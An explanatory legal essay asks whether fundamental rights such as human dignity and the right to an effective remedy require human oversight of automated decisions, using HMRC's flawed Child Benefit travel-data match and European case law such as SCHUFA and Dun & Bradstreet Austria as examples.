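# Do fundamental rights justify human oversight and effective remedies for algorithmic decisions?

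## What rights, duties and systems are at issue?

Automated decision systems are computer programs that make decisions about people, or produce a score or flag used to make them. Governments use these systems to look for benefit fraud, sort visa applications and direct police patrols, and companies use them to grant credit and to hire and dismiss workers. Many lawyers argue that constitutional rights, above all human dignity and the right to an effective remedy, oblige whoever uses such a system to keep people in charge of it, measure how often it errs and give those affected a way to correct the result. If they are right, parliaments in most of Europe cannot simply drop these duties when they become expensive, because constitutional rights bind parliaments too. Otherwise, the duties are ordinary legislation that the next majority may repeal.

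A British benefits case involves nearly all the ideas at issue. In 2025 Simon Pilbrow received a letter from HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, which also pays Child Benefit. HMRC had no record of his return from a five-day family holiday in Vienna in 2023 and had stopped the payments. The family had flown out of and back into Heathrow. Thousands of other parents received similar letters. Pilbrow's account appears in The Detail's *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*.

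The flag came from a data match, which the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, describes in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). The Home Office compared Child Benefit records with airline passenger data and returned the names of claimants who seemed to have left the country. The passenger data record intended journeys, so a parent who cancelled a trip could appear to have emigrated. They also cover only air travel, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry or across the Irish land border could appear never to have returned. The Home Office had advised HMRC not to use the data in isolation to determine residence, so in a 2024 pilot experienced staff first searched payroll tax records for signs that the claimant still worked in the UK. This check removed 12% of the matches. For the 2025 rollout, HMRC moved the check to the end of the process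 because the experienced staff were not available in time and it judged the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. By October, HMRC had suspended payments to 23,794 claimants.

HMRC's chief executive later told Parliament that the claimant was eligible in some 14,400 of about 23,700 closed cases (Marks, 2026). Roughly six in ten were therefore false positives, meaning people the system had wrongly flagged. HMRC attributes the gap between this result and the pilot's much better one to its decision to let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. If that is right, some of the 14,400 were not entitled.

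### The rights and whom they bind

A fundamental right is a person's claim against public power that a court can enforce, usually even against ordinary legislation. It binds a public body such as HMRC, but it binds an airline or a bank far less clearly, and whether such rights apply between private parties at all (their horizontal effect) is disputed. A right can forbid the state to do certain things, and it can also impose a positive obligation, which is a duty to take steps to protect people.

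The main instrument for Pilbrow is the European Convention on Human Rights, a 1950 treaty that binds 46 states, including the UK. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies it. Article 6 guarantees a fair hearing before an independent tribunal in disputes over civil rights, which the court has held to include rights to many welfare benefits. Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence. Article 13 gives people with an arguable complaint under the Convention the right to an effective remedy before a national authority, which need not be a court.

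The European Union's own Charter of Fundamental Rights has had the same legal status as the EU treaties since December 2009. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable, and the official explanation on the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 1* page calls dignity "the real basis of fundamental rights". Article 7 protects private and family life, and Article 8 protects personal data. If HMRC were an authority under the Charter, both articles would apply to its reuse of travel records and its demands for bank statements and a summary from the family doctor.

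Article 21 prohibits discrimination. Marks reports that HMRC sent enquiries to 826 claimants in Northern Ireland, of whom 744, or 90%, were eligible. Whether a difference in such rates between groups is unlawful would depend on its ground and justification, but nobody can raise the point without figures for each group. Article 41, on good administration, includes rights to a hearing before an adverse measure, access to one's file and a statement of reasons. It addresses only EU bodies, though national authorities owe similar duties under the general principles of EU law. HMRC suspended payments before it heard the claimants. Article 47 gives everyone whose rights under EU law an authority has violated an effective remedy "before a tribunal", which is more than Article 13 of the Convention requires.

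The Charter applies less widely than its language suggests. Under Article 51, it always binds EU institutions, but it binds member states "only when they are implementing Union law". In practice, a claimant must find another rule of EU law that governs the case, as the European e-Justice Portal's *Part III* explains. It is not enough that the EU has powers in the same field. Two judgments in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Field of application of the Charter of Fundamental Rights* (2021) illustrate this limit. Åkerberg Fransson, a Swedish fisherman, could rely on the Charter against a prosecution for tax fraud because part of the case concerned value added tax, which EU law obliges states to collect. Spanish workers who claimed back pay from the state after their dismissal could not rely on it, because the Spanish scheme had a different aim from the EU directive on insolvent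 employers.

The UK did not keep the Charter in its domestic law after Brexit, so most of HMRC's claimants could not rely on it. An EU state that ran the same data match would find it hard to avoid the Charter, at least in how it handled personal data, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers most such processing.

Where a Charter right corresponds to a Convention right, Article 52(3) gives it the same meaning and scope as a minimum, and EU law may provide more protection. National constitutions apply alongside the Charter and the Convention. Where EU law does not apply, only the national constitution and the Convention do. If a national constitution conflicts with the Charter, the Court of Justice gives the Charter precedence, according to *Fundamental rights, general principles of EU law and the Charter*.

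### The proportionality test

Most of these rights can be limited. Under Article 52(1) of the EU Charter (European Union, 2012), a limit must have a basis in law, leave the essence of the right intact, pursue a recognised objective or protect the rights of others, and be proportionate. *Exploring the Limits of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights* (Lenaerts, 2012) discusses these conditions in turn. The European Court of Human Rights applies a similar test under Article 8 of the Convention. Dignity is commonly held to be an exception because it is inviolable and so cannot be weighed against other interests.

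The HMRC case can illustrate how a court would proceed when the right at stake is claimants' private life. HMRC had a legal basis for the data match in the Digital Economy Act, and few would deny that its aim was legitimate, since it estimated Child Benefit fraud and error at £270 million in 2024-25, or 2% of spending. Suitability, the first part of the proportionality test itself, requires only that the measure help to achieve the aim. The data match would probably meet this requirement, since 61% of the claimants HMRC investigated in the pilot were ineligible, and even the rollout found about 9,300 ineligible claimants.

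The necessity test is harder to meet, because a measure fails it if a milder one would have served the aim about as well. When HMRC restarted the exercise in March 2026, it restored the payroll check as the first step and gave claimants a month to prove their eligibility before it suspended any payments. Almost half of the first 650 or so closed cases were ineligible, a higher rate than in the rollout. HMRC also already had enough information to clear many parents. After it brought back a simple form of the payroll check in late October 2025, it reinstated 5,327 payments automatically, without needing any documents from the parents. HMRC could reply that it had compared its approach with asking every claimant to reconfirm eligibility periodically, which would burden millions of families instead of thousands. It also now expects the savings to fall short of its original estimate of about £350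 million, and a milder measure that recovers much less money is not obviously an equal substitute.

The last step, often called the balance, weighs the public benefit of the measure against the harm to the people affected. HMRC says the rollout protected about £60 million, but 14,400 eligible families lost an income for a time, many after a form with more than 70 questions. It is unclear how long they went without it, because HMRC could not give the National Audit Office an average time for reinstating payments. A court would therefore have to assess the harm without knowing how long it usually lasted.

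### Four duties that share a name

Laws and commentators use "human oversight" for several arrangements, and an argument for one often doesn't support the others. A rule may require a person to decide each case, or to review a case when the individual affected asks. It may put a person in charge of the running system, with the power to halt it. Or it may require an institution to monitor performance by measuring errors across many cases and comparing groups.

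*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) separates some of these by what would happen if the human did nothing. If no decision would be made, the human is a gate. If the process would continue anyway, the human is a switch, able to divert it but not needed for it to work. An official who must sign every suspension is a gate, even if the signing is routine, while a supervisor who watches suspensions and can stop them is a switch. The paper also distinguishes supervision that can catch a decision before it takes effect from periodic review that can only improve later ones. Performance monitoring is mostly of the second kind. Review on request is also corrective, but the person affected has to start it, so it does nothing for those who never ask.

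HMRC had some version of each, but their quality varied widely. Staff suspended the payments. Claimants could ask for a Mandatory Reconsideration, which is an internal review, and could then appeal. Supervision was weak. An internal audit found that no senior official was responsible for the exercise as a whole, and that working-level staff had dropped the early payroll check without a formal risk assessment. HMRC stopped opening new cases at the end of October, after calls from claimants, press reports and questions from members of Parliament.

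The case is most instructive about monitoring. HMRC counted compliant and non-compliant claims and the losses it had prevented, but it did not directly measure what claimants went through. It also failed to notice at first that the period under examination had unintentionally grown from the past 12 months to the past five years. It had been tracking the rate at which records matched, which had not changed. Even a careful official could hardly have discovered the longer period from a single file, but statistics could not have restored Pilbrow's payments.

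### When a system that only assists still decides

HMRC told the National Audit Office that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff suspended the payments and judged the evidence. This matters legally because some of the strongest protections, such as those in Article 22 of the GDPR, apply to solely automated decisions, meaning those made without meaningful human involvement.

In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) found that few systems in European migration and asylum administration replace officials entirely. She classifies the systems by what they contribute to decisions. Automated triage distributes cases, such as by sending complicated applications to senior staff. Automated suspicion singles out people for further investigation. Automated evidence helps to prove a fact, as when Canadian authorities used a facial recognition match to argue that two sisters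 with refugee status were Kenyan and not Somali. These categories involve different rights. Automated suspicion raises questions of privacy and discrimination, while people must be able to see and contest automated evidence.

Officials may describe a tool as assisting decisions rather than making them. The UK Home Office defended a tool that sorted visa applicants by risk, partly on nationality, by saying that it only allocated applications and did not decide them. Applicants it rated as risky faced closer scrutiny, longer waits and more refusals. The Dutch government resigned in 2021 over a childcare benefits scandal in which officials also took the final decisions. Thousands of families fell into debt after a risk assessment that the government later called institutionally racist.

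HMRC's flag was automated suspicion in this sense, and it determined which families were investigated at all. With the payroll check gone, the remaining early checks covered matters such as death, Crown service abroad and existing enquiries, so the staff who suspended payments had little information that could contradict the travel data. In the week of 20 October they opened 5,240 cases. The flag also reversed the burden of proof, since a parent who did not answer in time lost the benefit without any evidence from the family. When parents did reply, an official read what they sent, and most got their money back. Officials therefore had a real part in the final decision but only a small one in the suspension, which caused the harm.

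The Court of Justice accepted a version of this reasoning for credit scores in *SCHUFA*, a judgment named after a German credit agency. It held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on it. Palmiotto welcomes the result but doubts that it will apply widely, because the evidence showed that the bank had hardly any discretion left. In most offices, it is harder to establish how much of a decision a human made.

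### What it means for a right to "justify" a duty

People who say that fundamental rights justify human oversight may mean any of three things and do not always say which. The early payroll check is an example.

On the most demanding reading, the right requires a check by a person before any suspension. HMRC would then violate the right by suspending without that check, whatever else it did, and no legislature bound by the right could replace the check with another measure, even one that protected claimants equally well.

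A more moderate claim is that the right requires some adequate safeguard, such as the check. HMRC could then drop the check only if it put another adequate safeguard in its place, for example by giving claimants a month's notice before suspending payments or by correcting mistakes within days. Much of the legal argument would be about which safeguards are adequate, and would therefore depend on evidence about how well each one works.

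The weakest claim is that the right gives a reason or a model for the measure. Concern for dignity or fair procedure may explain why a legislature adopts the measure, and may guide judges when they interpret the statute, but repealing the measure would breach no right. Charter provisions that contain "principles" have roughly this force. Under Article 52(5), courts can consider these provisions only when interpreting or reviewing acts that implement them.

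One can tell the claims apart by asking whether the right would be violated if the measure were absent. If it would be violated even with an equally good substitute in place, the right requires the measure itself. If it would be violated only without an adequate substitute, the right requires a safeguard but leaves the choice of safeguard open. If it would not be violated in either case, the right is a reason to adopt the measure but does not require it. Judgments do not always make this easy to determine, because a court that condemns a scheme tends to list what was missing, and a reader may take the list either as a set of conditions or as examples of what would have sufficed. The answer may also vary from duty to duty. For example, a right could require review on request but leave supervision of the running system to the legislature.

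## Does human dignity require a human decision-maker?

Dignity offers the most direct route from a fundamental right to a human decision-maker. It would also give the strongest result, because a state that may not weigh dignity against other interests could not plead cost or speed as a reason to leave a decision to software. The argument usually runs like this:

1. The state must not treat a person as a mere object.
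2. A solely automated decision treats the person as a data profile, and therefore as an object.
3. So a person must take the decision.

The conclusion follows only if we also assume that a human official would treat the person as more than a data profile, and much of the dispute is about whether officials do.

### From Kant to the German census

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1785 that one must always treat humanity as an end and never only as a means. People often use each other as means, for example when they take a taxi, but it is wrong to treat someone as nothing more than a means. The German constitutional lawyer Günter Dürig, drawing on Josef Wintrich, turned a similar idea into a legal test, under which the state violates dignity when it reduces a person to a mere object. German lawyers call this test the object formula.

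The link between Kant and the German courts' concept of dignity is less certain than many accounts suggest. *La dignité de la personne humaine* (2014), a study of the German case law, calls it only very probable. *On the Dignity of Man in Kant* (von der Pfordten, 2009) argues that Kant's *Groundwork* (1785) ties dignity to people's capacity to give themselves the moral law, not to the rule against treating them merely as means. If dignity rests on that capacity, excluding people from decisions about their own lives seems a more serious affront to it than using a computer to make those decisions.

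Germany's Federal Constitutional Court applied the formula to data collection in its *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969), known as the microcensus decision. The authorities had fined a woman in Bavaria 100 marks for refusing to answer a compulsory survey of 60 questions. The local court that heard her case objected to the questions about holidays of five days or more, which asked who had travelled, where they had stayed and how they had got there. The constitutional judges agreed that treating a person as a "mere object of the state" would violate dignity, and added that the state may not register and catalogue anyone's entire personality, even anonymously. But they upheld the questions because a holiday is conduct in the outside world, not part of a person's intimate life, and because the statisticians would make the answers anonymous. HMRC also collected facts about five-day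 holidays, but it attached them to names and stopped payments because of them, so it could not have relied on anonymity.

The better-known census decision, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), created a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets people decide who learns and uses their personal data. The judges derived it from the general right of personality, read together with dignity. They held that the census itself was compatible with dignity, but struck down the rules that let authorities compare census answers with the civil registers and pass them to other offices. They did so because those rules violated the personality right, which a legislature may limit proportionately. So even in this case, dignity shaped the right but was not the absolute barrier that the argument for a human decision-maker requires.

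The 1983 judges warned that computers could combine scattered records into something close to a data profile, a nearly complete picture of a person who had no adequate way to check its accuracy or how others used it. Celeste and De Gregorio point out in *Digital Humanism* that the judges did not discuss decisions made by computers.

### A French rule with a different reason

Celeste and De Gregorio trace the rule against solely automated decisions to a French bill that Jacques Chirac's government introduced in 1976. It barred courts and public authorities from relying solely on automated data processing for decisions that assessed someone's behaviour. The next article of the bill also gave everyone the right to know and contest the data and logic behind automated processing that harmed them.

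Parliament then set a stricter rule for courts than for everyone else, as French law still does. Under the 1978 law, a court could not base an assessment of human behaviour even partly on an automated profile of someone's personality. Public authorities and private bodies could use such profiles as long as they did not rely on them alone. The parliamentary committee that proposed the distinction wanted judgments to remain "certainly fallible, but essentially human", and did not want people to escape their responsibility for judging one another.

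For years no other European country had such a rule, and neither did the main international texts, the OECD's 1980 privacy guidelines and the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention. The EU adopted the French idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive. This gave people a right not to be subject to decisions with legal or other significant effects if the decisions rested solely on automated processing that evaluated, for example, their creditworthiness or performance at work. Article 22 of the GDPR largely repeats it. In its 1990 proposal for the directive, the European Commission explained that people have an interest in taking part in decisions that matter to them, and that they would lose their influence if powerful institutions decided solely on the basis of a person's "data shadow".

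This history supports the dignity argument less than one might expect. If making a decision without a human violated dignity in itself, it would be hard to explain why the French legislature protected defendants in court much better than people applying for a benefit or a loan. Moreover, the Commission's reason was that people lose influence over the outcome. A right to object might restore that influence without requiring a human to make the initial decision.

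Dignity helps explain why Europe and the United States took different approaches to automated data processing. *The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) compares how their laws developed. European countries created a right to a human in the loop to protect the dignity of the person whose data the computer processes. In the United States, law and policy promoted full automation as a way to secure fairness and objectivity. Both traditions start from the fact that a computer processes data without regard for the person concerned. Europeans tended to see this as a slight, while Americans tended to see it as a guarantee against favouritism. The history shows that the link between automation and indignity is a contested interpretation, though it doesn't establish which side was right.

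### Digital humanism

In one of the fullest statements of the dignity argument, Celeste and De Gregorio read into the GDPR a "digital humanism" that ranks human beings and their dignity above machines, technology and economic efficiency. Because the GDPR does not specify the constitutional values behind Article 22, they draw this principle from other sources, including the 1947 constitution of the German city-state of Bremen, which places the human being above technology and machines. They argue that human lives are too irregular for data to capture, and that even a machine that understood 99.9% of human nature should not alone decide important matters in someone's life, because of the 0.1% it would miss. They also recall the concentration camps, where the Nazis reduced people to serial numbers.

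Geddes (2022) argues in *The Death of the Legal Subject* that predictive algorithms draw their authority from facts about populations, while law is supposed to examine the individual. In *Personal Data as a Human Right*, Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026) object to a data economy that reduces people to datapoints, and call for limits on automation.

The argument about the missing 0.1% applies even more strongly to human officials, who miss far more. A caseworker who reads a benefit form knows almost nothing about the claimant's life, yet few people would say that this alone violates the claimant's dignity. Celeste and De Gregorio also argue that machines make mistakes and persist in them for longer than people do. This may be true, but it is a claim about accuracy, so it would not apply to a machine that made fewer mistakes and corrected them sooner.

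They also acknowledge that Article 22 of the GDPR has exceptions, although an inviolable right should have none. They answer that wherever the GDPR permits a solely automated decision, it also provides safeguards, above all the right to ask for human intervention afterwards, which lets the person demand a "re-humanisation" of the decision. If this answer works, a solely automated decision does not violate dignity so long as the person can have a human review it. This is a considerable concession, because the argument began as a case for having a human make the decision, not for review on request.

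### The clerk and the better machine

A clerk who sets a housing benefit by entering a claimant's income, rent and number of children into a fixed formula has no discretion and treats the claimant as three numbers. A program that applied the same formula would treat the claimant the same way, so if the program violates dignity, the clerk does too. Few people would accept that conclusion, since welfare states use fixed formulas partly to protect claimants from the whims of officials. Huq (2020) argues in *A Right to a Human Decision* that when the law has settled in advance which facts count, as with a numerical speed limit, a person gains little from the chance to tell a human about other facts.

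A defender of the human decision can reply that the clerk might notice a misread question or an absurd result and take the file to a superior. That would be valuable, but the value would come from the clerk's attention and power to act. HMRC's staff had little chance to notice such problems, and their part in the suspensions seems to have done little for the dignity of families like Pilbrow's.

German law shows that a human decision can treat people as objects. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute under which the defence minister alone could order a hijacked airliner shot down in certain circumstances. The court held that the state would be treating those on board as objects and depriving them of their rights.

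A machine might make fewer mistakes than the official it replaces. Huq cites an estimate by Berk, Sorenson and Barnes for domestic violence arraignments, the hearings at which an American judge decides whether to release a defendant. About 20% of those released offended again, and the researchers calculated that using machine forecasts could reduce this to 10%. Other researchers doubt that anyone can predict whether an individual will be violent. But if the estimate is even roughly right, insisting on the judge's own assessment would result in more people being assaulted.

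Because dignity may have nothing to do with accuracy, Huq also compares officials and machines on dignity itself, and doubts that the official always treats people with more dignity. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, a powerful stranger discusses a person's failings openly, ranks the person within minutes and may simply dislike them, while a machine shows no contempt. Huq suggests that welfare claimants, whom many people look down on, might find an automated process less humiliating, and mentions users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, who find it easier to talk to because they do not feel judged. However, Woebot's users chose it, and being refused income by a machine that nobody can argue with may also be humiliating. Huq offers the examples only as suggestive, but they show that whether people feel more respected by an official or by a machine is an empirical question, and that the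 answer may differ from one office to another.

Huq considers four possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, the interests of the person affected, the quality of the state's reasoning and the wider effects on society. He concludes that none of them supports a general right, and that appeals to dignity are of little use without a specific theory of dignity. He notes that a survey of US Supreme Court opinions found five meanings of the word. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", from a system that does not rely on flawed training data, meets common industry standards and respects due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses this proposal and suggests that the public's preference for human decisions may fade.

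Solove and Matsumi (2023) reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that pointing to the flaws of human decisions is not enough, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees. He excludes decisions with an ethical component from his argument because, in 2020, he saw no prospect of machines making them well in the foreseeable future. That exclusion is already dated, since Nevada has planned a tool that reads the transcript and documents of an unemployment benefit hearing, then gives its own analysis and recommends whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. Such appeals often turn on whether a worker had good cause to quit, which is partly a moral question. The case for leaving these decisions to humans now needs a reason that would still hold if machines improved further.

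### Attention to the individual

The word "dignity" often stands for more specific arguments, some of which hold up better. In *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, Binns (2022) develops the idea of individual justice, which requires assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalising from them. Because a system that learns from past cases generalises by design, Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. For example, a parent might have stayed abroad for months because a child fell ill there, which the designers of a data match never considered.

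Binns acknowledges that individual justice conflicts with consistency and sometimes with equal treatment, since officials who judge every case without comparison may give similar families different answers. Some people may also get more careful attention than others. Huq adds that wealth and education are likely to predict who asks for a human decision-maker, and that undeserving claimants will ask too. He would rather add the missing fact to the system's data, so that it decides the next case correctly. That is sensible for facts that recur, but it comes too late for the parent who raised the problem and does not help with circumstances that arise only once.

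On one point, Huq partly agrees with those who want individual treatment. He accepts group statistics for predictions but sees a problem when the state uses them to establish what someone did in the past. Such statistics resemble the evidence of a laptop's owner who knows that its screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. While out, the owner can reasonably bet that the screen is blue now, but a friend who walks past can see that it is. If the screen were another colour, the friend would believe something else, but the owner would make the same bet. Similarly, a person gains little by obeying the law if the state would reach the same finding anyway, so the law loses its power to deter. Huq regards deterrence as the state's interest, not the individual's.

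That seems hasty. A parent whom the authorities wrongly believe to have emigrated clearly has her own interest in evidence that would have looked different if she had left. But HMRC's payroll check could supply such evidence automatically. The laptop example is therefore a good argument for requiring evidence about the individual, but a weaker argument for requiring a person to read it.

### An answer from someone responsible

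Another argument is that a person whom the state harms should be able to put her case to someone who must answer it. The French committee's concern about responsibility and the Commission's concern about influence both support this argument. So does *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021), which proposes an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on the American constitutional guarantee of due process.

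Huq objects that states often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal, and that a defendant can find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. He also argues that automated decisions do have reasons, which the designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. But the designers settled those reasons in advance for everybody, so the reasons cannot take account of an objection that one person raises later. Huq admits he may not have a complete response to the legal philosopher T.R.S. Allan, who holds that the law's moral claim to people's allegiance depends on treating them as equal citizens with moral responsibility of their own.

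The reason to require an answer from a human is that an official can be held responsible for it. People can demand that she justify her answer, and she can be disciplined or dismissed if she can't. Software can't bear responsibility in this sense, although it can already produce a fluent and relevant reply, perhaps a better one than a tired official would write. This reason would not weaken as machines improved, though a society might one day accept that the agency as a whole is responsible.

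A signature alone does not meet the demand for a human decision-maker. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025), Nevada hoped its tool would cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would review each recommendation and either sign it or revise it. If he revised it, the state's employment department would investigate the discrepancy. He could therefore finish in minutes and avoid an investigation by signing. The claimant would receive a ruling signed by a person who might be unable to explain why she lost.

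### A judge who could stand in the dock

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) seek a defence of human judgment that would hold even if machines outperformed people. They argue from democratic equality that those who judge should themselves be open to judgment, so that the two sides could in principle change places. A juror knows she could one day be the defendant, which on this view makes her verdict an act of self-government. A machine does not face judgment in this way, and they write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants.

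Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), adds that this shared vulnerability makes mercy possible, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. Huq had already argued that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because nobody is entitled to it. Ebrahimi Afrouzi's *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (2023) questions the ideal itself, arguing that the possibility of changing places matters because it serves further ends. It may be necessary for those ends while humans judge, but a system with AI judges might achieve them by other means.

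The argument is strongest for the criminal trial, its main example. It applies poorly to much of public administration. A visa officer will never have to apply for a visa to her own country, so having a human decide visa applications does not satisfy the ideal either. An HMRC official with children can lose Child Benefit like anyone else, but this did not help the families whose payments staff suspended because of a faulty flag.

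### What dignity supports

None of the judgments considered here makes dignity the deciding ground for requiring a human decision-maker. The German court upheld the microcensus, based its partial annulment of the census law on the personality right, and in the airliner case invoked dignity against an order that a human would have given. The closest American judgment is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court held on due process grounds that a computer-generated risk score may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community.

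Scholars still treat the right to a human decision as a candidate for recognition. Shany (2023) calls it a putative human right and assesses the case for it against how earlier new rights won acceptance, such as through moral claims, an analysis of the problem and broad political support. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) reviews the right's purposes, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". He argues that the law should foster human agency by other means, alongside or instead of a human in the loop.

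Dignity supports human review on request better than it supports the other three duties called human oversight. Someone who can dispute a decision before a person with the power to change it takes part in the decision and is more than its object, whether the first decision came from a clerk, a formula or a very accurate machine. Dignity gives much weaker support to requiring a person to decide every case from the start, because that person may add nothing. Judgments of guilt are the exception, since the French rule and the argument from changing places both favour a human. Supervising the running system and monitoring its performance protect claimants mainly as members of a group, so accuracy and equality justify these duties more naturally than dignity does.

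Dignity gives a strong reason to let people challenge a decision and to make someone responsible for the reply, but it does not determine how the review should work, so a legislature could choose among several adequate forms. It does rule out review in name only. A parent who phones about a suspended payment has no real review unless the person who takes the call, or a colleague, has the authority to examine her evidence and restore the money.

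## What does the right to an effective remedy demand of an automated decision?

Dignity supports a real review but does not specify its form. The right to an effective remedy is more specific, because courts have worked out over decades, mostly in cases without computers, what a person needs to challenge a decision. An old legal maxim holds that every right must have a remedy. According to De Gregorio and Demková (2024), in *The Constitutional Right to an Effective Remedy in the Digital Age*, Article 47 of the EU Charter requires that people can reach a remedy and that the remedy works. Member states may design their own procedures, as long as these do not make it "virtually impossible or excessively difficult" to exercise rights under EU law.

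Article 13 of the European Convention sets a similar standard. In *Kudła v. Poland* (2000), the European Court of Human Rights held that a remedy must be effective in practice as well as in law. Kudła's trial for fraud had dragged on for years, and Polish law gave him no effective way to complain about the delay.

Neither article mentions automated decisions. To work out what they require of such decisions, one has to trace a person's case from the decision to its correction and ask at each stage what would go wrong if nobody could see how the system worked.

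### From decision to correction

People can't challenge a decision they don't know about, and if they don't know that an automated system shaped it, they may challenge the wrong thing. A benefit claimant notices when the money stops. But when the Home Office's tool rated a visa applicant as risky and an officer then refused her application, she had little reason to suspect that a rating existed. She might dispute the officer's view of her finances without mentioning the rating that led to the extra scrutiny. The GDPR requires those who make solely automated decisions to disclose that they do so. When an official makes the final decision relying on a flag, the duty to disclose the flag has to come from elsewhere, most plausibly from the duty to give reasons.

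The reasons for a decision must let the person decide, "with full knowledge of the relevant facts", whether it is worth going to court, and must let the court review the decision. De Gregorio and Demková take this test from a 2020 judgment about two people whom the Netherlands had refused visas because another member state objected. The Court of Justice held that the refusal must name the objecting state and the specific ground. Someone whom an office turns down because of another office's software is in much the same position. A clerk who knows only that the software raised a red flag cannot give adequate reasons.

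Next, the person needs an independent body to complain to, which need not be a court at first. In *Puškár* (2017), the Court of Justice accepted a Slovak rule that required people to take data protection complaints to an administrative authority before they could sue, because this spared the courts some work. EU law guarantees a court only as the last resort. Opacity makes it harder to complain by hiding who is responsible. If one body built the system, another supplied the data and a third sent the letter, the person may not know whom to complain about, or where.

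Recent EU legislation has made an effective remedy harder to obtain in one respect. People can complain to the company, complain to an independent supervisor or go to court, but the GDPR, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, each arrange these routes differently. De Gregorio and Demková argue that the overlap could frustrate access to a remedy, and that authorities will have to cooperate to prevent this. They also point out that many of the new duties, such as impact assessments and regular reports, are not direct remedies. These duties may make an operator more careful, but they give someone who has lost a benefit no way to get it back.

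The independent body must then be able to examine the case fully. In *Safeguarding the Right to an Effective Remedy in Algorithmic Multi-Governance Systems*, Jan (2023) quotes a Court of Justice judgment on tax information from Luxembourg, which held that the essence of Article 47 includes a court that can consider every relevant issue of fact and law. No limit on a Charter right may destroy its essence, so a court that had to accept a risk score as given would not satisfy Article 47, and the state could not justify the arrangement by showing that it was cheap or that the scores were usually right.

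How much the court needs to know about the system depends on the dispute. A parent who can prove with payslips that she never left Britain does not need to understand HMRC's data match, because a judge can establish her residence without it. A credit score, by contrast, predicts what someone will do, so a judge has no separate fact to check it against and can assess it only by asking what data went in and what the system did with them. Operators cannot always answer those questions. Jan notes that with neural networks it may be impossible to identify which datasets determined an output, so a duty to identify them would require simpler models.

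Finally, the body must be able to put things right in time. For a benefit claimant, this means restoring her payments, paying the arrears and correcting the record, since otherwise the system may flag her again the following month. If other offices have copied the flag and nobody knows which ones, winning in court may change very little. When the harm would be irreversible, the remedy must come before the harm occurs. In *Gebremedhin v. France* (2007), which concerned an Eritrean asylum seeker at a Paris airport, the Strasbourg court held that someone who risks torture or similar treatment on return must have a remedy that automatically suspends the removal.

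### A phone contract for ten euros a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union made it much clearer how good an explanation must be. A mobile phone operator had refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything beyond what it had already told her.

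In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the agency. The agency had told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but this did not enable her to understand how it had arrived at its prediction. The ruling became final, but the agency added nothing to its explanation. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to act because it thought the agency had already done enough.

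CK then went to the Vienna Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to determine what information the agency had to give her. The expert concluded that the agency had to disclose at least the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also said that, to let CK check this information, the agency had to supply a list of scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

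The Vienna court had good reason to want so much detail, because there were clear signs that the explanation CK had received was false. The score the agency had disclosed to her showed very good credit, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not afford €10 a month.

Scholars had argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation. As Mike (2026) describes the debate in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi thought the regulation required certain disclosures but not a full explanation, while Selbst and Powles, and also Kaminski, thought its transparency rules implied more. The Court of Justice of the European Union recognised a "genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the mechanism works and the result in the particular case. It reasoned that people cannot use the remedy in Article 22, which lets them contest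 certain automated decisions, unless they understand the decision, so the right to information must give them enough to understand it.

However complex its system is, the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that CK can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that it might suffice to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. For example, if she learned that the system would have passed her had she lived longer at the same address, she could check whether the agency had her address history right and decide whether to dispute it.

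Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held this incompatible with the GDPR, which requires weighing the interests in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the other side may see. For this, the Court of Justice relied on an earlier case that allows disclosure as far as necessary to guarantee people the effective enjoyment of their rights under Article 47 of the Charter.

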